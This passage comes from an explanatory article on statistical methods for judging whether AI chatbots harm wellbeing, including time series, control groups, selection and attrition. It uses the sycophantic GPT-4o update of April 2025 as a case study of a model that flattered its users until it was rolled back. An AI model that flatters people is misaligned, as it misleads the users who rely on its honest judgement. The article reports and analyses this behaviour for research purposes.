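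The estimate for a switch also includes the effects of anything else that changed while it was on. The largest estimate in Zhai and colleagues' main model is a fall of 2.55 points in poor mental health after American health authorities published findings about a new virus in January 2020. That news is very unlikely to have improved mental health so much. The estimate more likely reflects some other change around that date, perhaps a seasonal one. The estimates for the vaccine stages could contain the same kind of error, and so could those from a chatbot study with a switch for each model release.

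The vaccine stages had an advantage over chatbot releases because each opened access to a known group. If the June 2022 authorisation relieved parents, the fall should have been larger among people with children at home. As expected, it was 1.42 points among them, compared with a non-significant 0.55 among people without children at home. A new chatbot model usually reaches users of every age within days.

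### An update that lasted a few days

The date problem largely disappears when a company changes a product that people already use. The sycophantic GPT-4o update has unusually precise dates, which OpenAI published in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout began |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Late at night, new instructions to the model reduced the flattery |
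| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so users had no reason to react early, although a small number had tried it in a test.

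If the update made people feel worse and the effect wore off quickly, daily data should show two breaks:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + c1·D1(t) + c2·D2(t) + e(t)

D1 switches on with the update and D2 with the rollback. Suppose that 20% of users say they feel lonely on an ordinary day, and that the update raises this to 21%. Then c1 is +1, and c2 is −1 as loneliness returns to 20%. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list introducing and then withdrawing an intervention among the ways to guard against other causes. Rising rents could not explain the pattern, because their effect would have to begin with the update on Friday and end with the rollback the following Tuesday.

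Two opposite breaks are much stronger evidence than one against a slow or permanent cause, but they are weaker evidence against a brief one because both depend on the same few days. If loneliness was high on those days by chance, both the rise and the fall would appear. The update was also at full strength only from Friday to Sunday, and people may feel different at weekends anyway. An analyst should therefore use many other weekends as placebo dates and check whether this one stands out.

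A pattern is less likely to be due to chance when more time passes between introduction and withdrawal. *The impacts of withdrawal and replacement of general practitioner services* studies Tennant Creek, a remote Australian town that lost its family doctor service and later got a replacement. It uses 13 years of quarterly data to examine how each change affected air ambulance use. Few companies would leave a faulty update in place long enough for a similar study.

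Three days of exposure can reveal only effects that appear and fade within days, such as a change in mood. The PHQ-9, which asks about the past 14 days, could barely register them. A symptom present on three of those days would normally count as "several days", which scores 1. Someone who was otherwise well but had all nine symptoms for those three days would score 9, one short of the threshold for depression.

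Slower harms would not follow this pattern. A person who became convinced of a delusion that weekend would not recover because OpenAI restored the old model on Monday, and might not reach a hospital until June. The data would then show a rise with no matching fall, or a rise that began after the rollback. The absence of two breaks therefore wouldn't show that the update was harmless, and it would be even weaker evidence that months of talking to a less sycophantic chatbot are safe.

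## How can a chatbot's effect be told apart from other events at the same time?

Knowing exactly when something was released doesn't show whether it caused a later change. On 31 March 2017 Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl who takes her own life. Suicide prevention groups feared that vulnerable teenagers would imitate her, and youth suicides in the United States were unusually high that April. Researchers all use the same national death records but still disagree about whether the series was the cause.

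### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, fitted a segmented regression to monthly suicide rates among Americans aged 10 to 17 from January 2013 to December 2017. After adjusting for trend and season, they found that the rate rose by 29% in April 2017 (95% interval 9% to 53%). Using a separate forecast, they estimated 195 excess deaths from April to December. They had expected girls to be affected most because the show's main character is a girl, but the rise was clear only among boys.

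The interval for the 195 extra deaths, 168 to 222, is too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats only those 195 deaths as subject to chance. But about 1,350 people in this age group died by suicide in those nine months, and even with a perfect forecast, chance alone would move a total of that size by about 72 either way.

Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used an ARIMA model, a baseline starting in 1999 and a slightly wider age group, 10 to 19. They estimated 94 additional suicides from April to June, a rise of 13% (5.5% to 21.1%). The estimated rise occurred in both sexes and was proportionally larger among girls.

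Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the trend and autocorrelation from the monthly rates that Bridge and colleagues had used. The suicide rate among boys in April was still 0.173 per 100,000 above the usual monthly rate of about 0.47. However, it had been almost exactly as high in March, before anyone could watch the series.

| Study | Ages | Boys | Girls |
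|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | 10–17 | +35% in April | +15%, not significant |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues | 10–19 | +12% from April to June | +22% from April to June |
| Romer | 10–17 | High in April, but equally high in March | Small rise in April, not significant |

### Which choices changed the answer?

Much of the disagreement is about the trend. Suicide among young people had been rising since 2008, and among young men aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Romer argues that Bridge and colleagues forecast almost no rise for 2017, and so attributed to the show a rise that had other causes. Romer used a trend line that could curve upwards and found no excess suicides among boys for April to June as a whole. But Romer fitted this curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the show had raised suicides for the rest of 2017, the curve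 would have bent upwards to follow them and hidden part of the effect.

The researchers also disagree about whether publicity for the series could have raised suicides in March. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, reply that Netflix had been showing trailers since 1 March, and that their estimates held up whether they counted March as before the release, as after it, or left it out. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, finds it implausible that a trailer could do as much harm as the series, and cites a study in which Google searches about suicide didn't noticeably rise until 6 April. Netflix made a similar argument, pointing to increases among girls in November 2016 and March 2017, both before the release, according to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019).

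Seasonal patterns also mattered. Romer's first reanalysis did not adjust for season, which Bridge and colleagues criticised. Romer later obtained weekly counts for 2013 to 2018, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* describes the result. Adolescent suicides tend to rise in spring and drop in summer, when schools are closed. Once Romer removed this pattern and the longer trend, nothing unusual remained in April 2017. Both of the original studies had also adjusted for season, so the dispute is about how to make the adjustment. Bridge and colleagues used smooth waves, which may be a poor fit for a pattern tied to the school calendar.

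*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, included a separate indicator for March in the American data and added a Canadian study. It estimated that suicides were 18% higher after the release (9% to 27%). Members of the meta-analysis team had led both studies, and the meta-analysis found signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished. In 2024 the team wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that Romer's weekly analysis gave no valid reason to doubt the earlier findings. Romer's reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor*, again pointed to March.

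Youth suicides were clearly high in the spring of 2017. The rise in March makes the show a less convincing explanation, at least for boys, but it doesn't rule out some effect in April. More elaborate models of the same national totals are unlikely to show whether there was one, because each has to assume how many suicides there would have been in April without the show.

### What else was happening when ChatGPT launched?

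*13 Reasons Why* was a relatively easy case. Of the Twitter users who first posted about it between April and June 2017, 84% did so in April, so researchers had to worry mainly about other events that spring. ChatGPT has been spreading since November 2022, and anything that has changed wellbeing since then could be mistaken for its effect. Some of the rival causes push the result in opposite directions:

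| Event in the United States | Date | Likely effect on distress | How it would make chatbots look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 988 crisis line opens | July 2022 | Down | Protective |
| Distress from the pandemic fades | From 2021 | Down | Protective |
| Pupils return after pandemic school closures | 2020–2022 | Up among teenagers | Harmful |
| States resume removing people from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes | April 2023 | Up | Harmful |
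| States begin to restrict phones in schools | From 2023 | Down, if the restrictions help | Protective |

The entry on schools follows from the seasonal pattern that Romer found. *In-person schooling and youth suicide*, a study summarised on suicideinfo.ca, also reports that suicides among 12- to 18-year-olds are highest in school months. If school closures temporarily lowered teenage suicides, a baseline that includes the closure period could make a return to the usual level look like harm from the chatbot.

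For any study of suicide, the most serious rival explanation is the 988 crisis line, which has let Americans call or text a counsellor since July 2022. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides* (2026) describes a study by Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who forecast suicides among people aged 15 to 34 from earlier trends. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths from July 2022 to the end of 2024, compared with 39,901 expected, which is 4,372 fewer, or about 1,750 a year.

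ChatGPT was available for 25 of those 30 months. An analyst who didn't know about 988 could set the start of the intervention at November 2022, find a similar shortfall in deaths and mistakenly credit ChatGPT with saving thousands of young people. An analyst could just as easily miss real harm. If chatbots had caused 1,000 deaths a year in this age group while the crisis line prevented 2,750, total deaths would still be 1,750 below the forecast.

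The four months between the two launches do little to separate their effects, because use of the 988 crisis line has also grown gradually. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Any benefit from 988 would therefore have grown over the same years as any effect of chatbots.

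Patel and colleagues had some evidence linking the fall in suicides to the crisis line in particular. In the ten states where answered calls increased most, suicides were 18.2% below the forecast, compared with 10.6% in states where use grew least. HMP Global, a healthcare publisher, reports that the researchers found no similar fall among Americans over 65, who are less likely to call, or in England, which has no comparable line. People in England could also use ChatGPT, so if it had caused the American fall, suicides would probably have fallen there too.

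### Control series

England serves here as a control series. The calculation subtracts one gap from another:

effect = (observed − expected, exposed group) − (observed − expected, control group)

In the invented country from earlier sections, the share of adults with depression was 0.5 points above the expected path in the year after a chatbot launched. Suppose that country and a neighbour without the chatbot both had a recession, which put the neighbour's share 0.3 points above its own expected path. The estimated effect of the chatbot is then 0.5 minus 0.3, or 0.2 points.

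Subtracting the control country's change removes the effect of a recession only if the recession hit both countries equally hard. If it added 0.5 points in the country with the chatbot and 0.3 in the control, the recession would account for a 0.2-point difference even if the chatbot did nothing. The control must also have no large shocks of its own, and the chatbot must not affect it. Similar paths before the launch make it more believable that the recession affected both countries equally, but they can't show how each country would respond to a new shock.

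A control series also has its own random scatter. If both series are equally noisy and the monthly errors within each are independent, the margin for the difference is:

0.35 × √(2 × (1 − r))

Here 0.35 is the margin for one country alone, and r is the correlation between the two countries' errors in the same month. The margin grows to 0.50 points when r = 0, stays at 0.35 when r = 0.5, and shrinks to 0.22 when r = 0.8. A control that doesn't move with the outcome therefore adds noise and removes little bias.

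The choice of control determines which other causes researchers can rule out. England can help isolate the effect of the 988 crisis line. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT, researchers would need a place that had the crisis line and everything else that happened in the United States but no chatbots, and no such place exists.

### Synthetic controls

When no single country resembles the exposed one, researchers can combine several. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unexposed populations, with weights chosen so that the average matches the exposed population before the event. The weights are usually zero or positive and add up to 100%. These invented figures show the percentage of adults with depression:

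| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the chatbot | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Country A | 10.0 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Country B | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| 60% A and 40% B | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

Neither A nor B would be a good control alone, but the mixture matches all three years before the launch. It predicts 13.4% for year 4, so the estimated effect is again 0.2 points.

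The method assumes that a mixture of countries that matched the exposed country before the launch would have kept matching it without the chatbot. A close match over many years, through both good and bad periods, is some evidence for this. A match over three years is weak evidence, because with a dozen countries to choose from, software can often find weights that fit by chance. The exposed country's outcomes must also lie within the range of the others. If its depression rate were higher than in every comparison country, no weighted average of their rates could match it. Every country with a positive weight has to be free of the chatbot, so a synthetic control needs several unexposed populations rather than the one an ordinary control needs.

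### Outcomes that the event should not change

Bridge and colleagues instead kept the population the same and changed the outcome. They repeated their analysis for a negative-control outcome, homicides, which also respond to social conditions but which *13 Reasons Why* was unlikely to affect. If homicides had also jumped in April 2017, a broader cause would have been likely. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, they rose by an estimated 1%.

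The interval for the homicide estimate runs from a fall of 18% to a rise of 24%, so homicides could have risen nearly as much as the estimated rise in suicides. A fairer test compares the two directly. Suic

ides rose by 28% relative to homicides, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2% to a rise of 67% if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The homicide result is therefore weaker evidence against the series than it first appears.

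A negative control also detects only rival causes that affect both outcomes. If the school calendar raises suicides in spring but has little effect on homicides, homicides would stay level whether or not Romer's explanation is right. Similarly, checking traffic deaths after ChatGPT's launch couldn't rule out an effect of the 988 crisis line, because the line wouldn't affect most of those deaths. An outcome that did respond to a crisis line would probably also respond to a chatbot that people confide in, which would make it unsuitable as a negative control.

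### Stack Overflow had comparison forums

One early effect of ChatGPT was easier to isolate. ChatGPT could instantly answer many of the questions that programmers asked each other on the website Stack Overflow. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared periods before and after the launch and found that the number of questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%, from 212,775 to 157,187. This comparison alone can't separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline that was already under way or from a slump in programming jobs.

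*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, a 2023 preprint by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (published in 2024), compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums about mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then less capable. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these forums. The 16% and 26% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the fall had other causes.

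Each comparison forum has a weakness. Some Russian and Chinese programmers probably got around the restrictions, and the war in Ukraine disrupted the lives of many programmers in Russia. People asking about mathematics may have tried ChatGPT even when its answers were poor. But a problem specific to Russia is unlikely to also distort the comparison with mathematics forums. The effect also appeared greater for programming languages on which the models had more training data, as one would expect if people were asking ChatGPT instead of posting.

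Comparing Stack Overflow with other forums can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of events that affected only Stack Overflow. The site temporarily banned AI-generated answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's launch, according to a notice cited in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). The ban may have removed some posts or discouraged people from writing them. Because the ban was a response to ChatGPT, its effect should be included when estimating the launch's total effect on the site, but not when estimating how many people stopped asking questions there because a chatbot answered them.

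### Why is there no such comparison for wellbeing?

Few large populations remain without chatbots. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time, so some campuses went without it for a while, but ChatGPT became available in much of the world on the same day. China restricts ChatGPT but has popular chatbots of its own, and a large counselling platform there introduced an AI agent as early as February 2023.

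Places where hardly anyone uses a chatbot tend to be poor, isolated, at war or under tight internet controls, so their wellbeing changes differently for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing young people with older people in the same country, fewer of whom use chatbots, is more convenient but still can't separate a chatbot's effect from other events. The pandemic, the crisis line and changes in schools all affected the two age groups differently.

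Stack Overflow was also easier to study because the outcome, posting, was narrow. Americans' use of ChatGPT gave a Russian programmer who couldn't use it little reason to post less on a Russian forum. But people's wellbeing depends on others, so chatbots can change it even for those who never use one.

### When the control group uses chatbots too

Suppose a chatbot causes two extra cases of depression per 100 users, and half the adults in a country use it. The true effect on the country is 1.0 percentage point. If some people in the control country also use the chatbot, the comparison subtracts the harm done to them:

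estimated effect = 2 × (share using it in the exposed country − share using it in the control country)

| Adults using chatbots in the control country | Estimated effect (points) | Cases per 100 users, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2 ± 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 2 ± 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 ± 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 2 ± 5.0 |

With 40% use in the control country, the estimated effect shrinks by four-fifths. The last column corrects for this by dividing the estimate by the difference in use between the countries, which is 10 percentage points in the bottom row. The correction gives the right answer on average, but it also enlarges the margin of error. The margin on the difference between the countries is 0.50 points before the correction, assuming the errors in the two series are unrelated. After it, the data in the bottom row are compatible with anything from three cases prevented per 100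 users to seven caused.

The study of the 988 crisis line has the same difficulty. People in states where use of the line grew least could still call it, so the 7.6-point difference between the two groups of states (18.2 minus 10.6) leaves out any lives the line saved in those states. The overall shortfall of 11% includes those lives, but it also includes the effect of anything else that lowered suicides below the forecast.

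Correcting for the share of users assumes a chatbot affects only the people who use it. Suppose two in every 100 users become depressed because of a chatbot, and one in every 100 non-users does because friends have withdrawn. Comparing users with non-users would find one extra case per 100 users, half the true number. In a country where half the adults use chatbots, the true rise would be 1.5 points, but multiplying the estimate by the share of users would give 0.5 points.

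If chatbots affect users and non-users in opposite directions, comparing the two groups exaggerates the effect on users and can give the wrong sign for the effect on the whole country. In the first section's invented example, a chatbot raised users' life satisfaction by 0.1 points and lowered non-users' by 0.2 points. The comparison would show a benefit of 0.3 points, although the country's average had fallen.

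## What if users differ from non-users, and change over time?

People decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, when to start and when to stop. Comparing users with non-users can therefore mislead even if chatbots affect nobody except their users. Four things can go wrong:

- People who are already distressed may be more likely to use a chatbot.
- They may start at an unusually bad moment and then recover for other reasons.
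- The mix of people who use chatbots changes from year to year.
- Some people drop out of a study, and they may be doing better or worse than those who stay.

These are all forms of selection, and each needs a different remedy. Selection is any process that makes the people who use a chatbot, or the people researchers measure, differ from other people in ways related to wellbeing.

### Do unhappy people use chatbots more?

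Frequent users report more depression. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least once a day. Of these daily users, 32% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, compared with 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, income and other background traits, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62). Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users, so among daily users, heavier use did not go with a higher score.

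A little selection would be enough to produce this result. In the survey's raw numbers, about 12.5% of people with depression used AI daily, against 9.5% of people without it. If depression makes people that much more likely to use AI, the whole difference would appear even if AI harmed nobody. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit this explanation as well as they fit harm from AI. They had no data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which could have led to both depression and heavy use.

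Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can show whether chatbot use or poor wellbeing came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, the effect seemed to run both ways. A study of students summarised in *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse.

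Users also differ in how they use chatbots, so a study could find them better or worse off than average depending on which users it counts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI. Those with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship, and companionship users reported lower wellbeing. Yet people who used the app more intensively, for any purpose, reported higher wellbeing.

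In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different types of conversation with a chatbot, by text or voice, for four weeks. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness. But participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot each day, and those who spent longer tended to be lonelier, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. The extra time may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have wanted more of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it randomised the type of conversation, not the time spent.

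### Starting at a low point

Distress comes and goes, and people look for help when it is high. After an unusually bad month, the next is likely to be better whether or not they found help. This is called regression to the mean. If the month-to-month autocorrelation is 0.5, the expected excess over a person's usual level halves each month. For a person whose PHQ-9 score is usually 6 and who starts using a chatbot at 10, the expected scores in the next three months are 8, 7 and 6.5.

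In national figures these swings mostly cancel out, because in any month some people are getting worse while others recover. But researchers who study users often align each person's data on the date of first use. This makes everyone's bad months coincide, so the average peaks there.

The peak can look like benefit or harm, depending on what came before it. If distress built up gradually, the scores in the three months before first use might be 6.5, 7 and 8, a mirror image of the recovery. If it followed a sudden event such as a breakup, they might be 6, 6 and 6. In this table the chatbot has no effect at all:

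| How the analyst estimates the effect over the next three months | Gradual build-up | Sudden event |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the score at first use | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Compare with the average of the three months before | 0 | +1.2 |
| Compare with a line extended from the three months before | −3.0 | +1.2 |

If people sign up for a chatbot when they are distressed, a study that surveys them at sign-up and again later will tend to find that the chatbot helped, even if it had no effect. An interrupted time series overstates the benefit even more when the distress built up gradually, because it extends the worsening trend past sign-up and compares users against that. When the distress followed a sudden event, the slow recovery appears as harm from the chatbot.

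It is unclear how often people start using chatbots at a low point. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, by Yunhao Yuan and colleagues, includes interviews with 18 users, many of whom first tried a companion when they were lonely or had nobody to turn to. One had lost a partner and chose a character who resembled her. But Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that major life events did not predict more chatbot use in Folk and Dunn's data. Folk and Dunn's surveys were four months apart, though, so they could easily miss someone who turned to a chatbot the week after a breakup.

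### Can matching make the groups comparable?

The main part of the study by Yuan and colleagues compares 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" with three groups: people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and general Reddit users. It uses each person's posts from the year before and the year after a key date, which for Replika users was their first post in a Replika forum.

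The researchers used two methods to make the comparison fair. First, they matched users with non-users who had similar propensity scores. A person's propensity score is the estimated probability that someone with their posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress would be in the Replika group. They then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the comparison group's before-and-after change from the users' change, much as researchers do with a control series. This removes the effect of anything that makes one group permanently lonelier than the other.

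By this method, relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the share expressing suicidal thinking rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The results are worrying, but neither method fully accounts for selection.

Matching works only on traits the researchers can observe, and it left some differences even in those. The largest fell from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under the usual limit of 0.25. For comparison, in the trial where people gave up chatbots for two weeks, loneliness changed by about 0.1 standard deviations. Matching also kept only 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users. Those it dropped included people unlike anyone in the comparison groups, and a companion may affect these people most.

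Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences between users and non-users, but not differences that develop later. *The effects of patient education programs on medication use*, a study of asthma and lung disease that combined the same two methods, notes that they can't correct for a change in health after matching. Similarly, if someone downloads Replika after their partner leaves, the breakup wouldn't show in their earlier posts.

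The date of someone's first post in a Replika forum is also a weak guide to when they started using the app. People may use Replika for months before they post about it, and some may post for the first time because something has gone wrong, such as the removal of erotic role-play early in 2023. A person might also write more about loneliness after that date simply because they had found a place to discuss it.

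Matching can even create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose that 6% of a typical Replika user's posts express loneliness, compared with 2% for a typical Reddit user, and that the researchers match people at 4%. The selected Replika users were having an unusually good year, and the comparison users an unusually bad one. If each group then moves halfway back to its usual rate, the Replika users rise to 5% and the comparison users fall to 3%. Difference-in-differences would show a harm of 2 percentage points, caused entirely by regression to the mean.

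*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. The risk of creating bias is greatest when the groups started far apart and the outcome varies a lot from one period to the next, according to *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Effects of Pre-Kindergarten Education on Pediatric Asthma*. This kind of bias may have affected the Replika study. Expressions of loneliness hardly changed among the Replika users (+0.03 on the study's scale of average changes) but fell in all three comparison groups (−0.30 to −0.47), so almost all of the apparent harm comes from the decline in the comparison groups. The result for suicidal thinking is harder to dismiss, because roughly half of the difference was an increase among the Replika users.

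### When the user base changes

Even if no individual changes, the average user can. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's early users are distressed, compared with 20% of those who join later:

| | Early users | Later users | Average distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90% of all users | 10% | 11% |
| Third year | 50% | 50% | 15% |

The average rises by 4 percentage points, although everyone feels the same as before. This is composition change, and it can also hide harm. If the mix moved the other way, from 50/50 to 90/10, while the chatbot raised distress by 2 percentage points in both groups, the average would fall from 15% to 13%.

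ChatGPT's user base has changed about as much as the one in this example. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenAI's records and found that about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the first few months, but only 48% did by June 2025. Use has also grown faster in poorer countries, and the age gap has narrowed somewhat. If depression were 5 percentage points more common among women than among men, the change in gender alone would raise the depression rate among users by 1.6 points, about three times the half-point gap in the invented country's depression survey.

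A comparison group doesn't solve this problem if each survey has new respondents. According to *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (2023), most difference-in-differences methods assume that the mix of people stays the same. *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) shows that a common way of adjusting for people's traits generally gives biased results when the mix changes.

Analysts can instead reweight the later users to match the earlier mix. In the example, counting early users as 90% and later users as 10% in both years correctly gives 11% each time. But this works only for recorded traits. A company may know a user's country and age, but it probably doesn't know how many close friends they had before signing up.

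A better option is to follow people who joined at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues did this to learn why the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to 73% in a year. The share had grown nearly as much among the earliest users as among all users, so most of the change came from people using ChatGPT differently rather than from new kinds of people joining. OpenAI could divide a measure of wellbeing by sign-up date in the same way. Results for one sign-up group might not apply to others, because early users have consistently sent more messages per person than later ones, and Zhao and colleagues found that giving up chatbots reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer.

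### When people stop answering

Following the same people keeps new users from affecting the results, but the results can still change when people leave (attrition). Suppose a company surveys 1,000 users inside its app, and 100 of them are distressed. An update then distresses another 100, and 120 of the 200 distressed users stop using the app. Of the 880 who remain, 80 are distressed, so the measured rate falls from 10% to about 9% even though the update doubled the number of distressed people.

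Attrition is the main weakness of the best-known study to find no harm. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on the earlier cross-sectional survey by imitating a randomised trial. Researchers using this method describe the trial they would have liked to run, then select and weight survey participants so that the two groups resemble its arms. Here, one group used AI at least several times a week and the other used it less. By the follow-up, the frequent users' PHQ-9 depression scores had changed by 0.18 points less than the others' (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59), which is not a significant difference.

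The data came from three survey waves between June 2024 and January 2025. Of the 19,099 people in the first survey, only 3,109 (16%) returned. This would bias the result if people whom AI had harmed were less likely to return. If people left for reasons unrelated to AI or their mood, as many members of commercial survey panels do, the low return rate would only make the result less precise.

Suppose frequent use raises depression scores by 8 points in one person in ten and doesn't affect the rest. The average harm is then 0.8 points, which is outside the reported interval. If 17.5% of the unaffected people return but only 5% of those who got worse do, about 16% return overall, as in the real study. The average harm among those who return is 0.25 points, well inside the interval. Weighting can correct for differences measured in the first survey, but the affected people got worse after that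 survey.

The study could also have missed harm in two ways. It measured change from the first survey, so any harm from earlier use was already in the starting scores. And a few people could have been harmed a lot even if the average effect is small. An average rise of 0.5 points, which is within the interval, could mean that one frequent user in 20 became 10 points more depressed while the rest stayed the same. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups with different effects and found none, but they could only find groups that share traits the survey recorded.

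HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the team's conclusion that selection may explain the earlier cross-sectional result and that the average effect is probably modest. That is a reasonable reading of the two studies together, but it doesn't cover longer periods and can't rule out serious harm to a minority.

The Character.AI panel kept more of its participants, but those who returned were not typical of the original group. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users, then surveyed 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. More than half of the original group had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, so the researchers could not contact them. At the start, those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively and had lower wellbeing. By a rough calculation from the published figures, their average wellbeing would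 be about 0.2 standard deviations lower than that of the whole original group even if nobody had changed.

To correct for this, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which first estimates each person's chance of returning, then adds a term to the main analysis that is larger for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. If unrecorded traits affect both returning and wellbeing, this term should absorb their influence. The method works best with a trait that affects whether people return but has no other connection with wellbeing. The researchers used the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific. This strongly predicted who returned, but people who do a lot of paid surveys may also be short of money or spend more time alone. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't remove all bias from unobserved causes.

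The panel has limitations besides attrition. People who used the chatbots more in the first survey tended to use them more in the second, and those who used them more in the second had lower wellbeing. But after the researchers accounted for later use, early use did not predict wellbeing a year on. The link therefore depends on use and wellbeing reported in the same survey, so it could arise because unhappy people use chatbots more. Of the 439 participants who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers counted them as having zero use, and leaving them out did not change the results. If some of them quit because their lives had improved, their data would make chatbots look harmful.

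Randomised trials also lose participants, but it is easier to judge how much this matters. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group finished, against 74% of the one-day group. This may be because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. About one in seven of the finishers in the two-week group might therefore have dropped out if they had been in the one-day group. For these extra finishers to explain the whole effect on loneliness, their loneliness would have to have fallen by about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's, which is possible but would be a large difference. Correcting for dropout also left the estimate about the same.

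### Counting everyone

A series that covers the whole population avoids much of this, because it counts people whether or not they use a chatbot. Take 1,000 adults, of whom 120 have depression in both years, and a chatbot that affects nobody. In the second year another 300 people start using it, 60 of them with depression:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users with depression | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |
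| Non-users with depression | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| Everyone | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

Depression seems to surge among users and fall among non-users, but the total doesn't change because people only moved from one row to the other. It also doesn't matter whether they started using chatbots at their worst moment or later quit, since the total includes them throughout.

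But the effect on users is harder to see when the figures include everyone else, and a population series can't show whether a small average change came from slight harm to many people or severe harm to a few. Using a population series also brings back the problem of separating the rollout's effect from those of recessions, crisis lines and everything else that changed nationwide at the same time.

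Population figures can also have selection problems. Death records cover nearly everyone, but surveys only cover people who agree to answer. If people who spend their evenings talking to a chatbot stop responding to government surveys, the national average will leave out some of the people who are most important to include.

Comparing age groups within the population can't rule out other events as causes, but it avoids selection into use. Becoming depressed may lead someone to start using ChatGPT, but it doesn't change their age group.

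## Does the outcome measure itself change after launch?

Even a series that covers the whole population can mislead if the outcome measure changes. When a survey moves from telephone to web, analysts know the date and can check for a jump. Chatbots tend to change measurement more gradually, as doctors start asking patients about chatbots, companies revise the software that detects distress, and people let AI rewrite their posts. These changes happen during the same years that chatbots might be affecting wellbeing.

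### Chatbots in psychiatric notes

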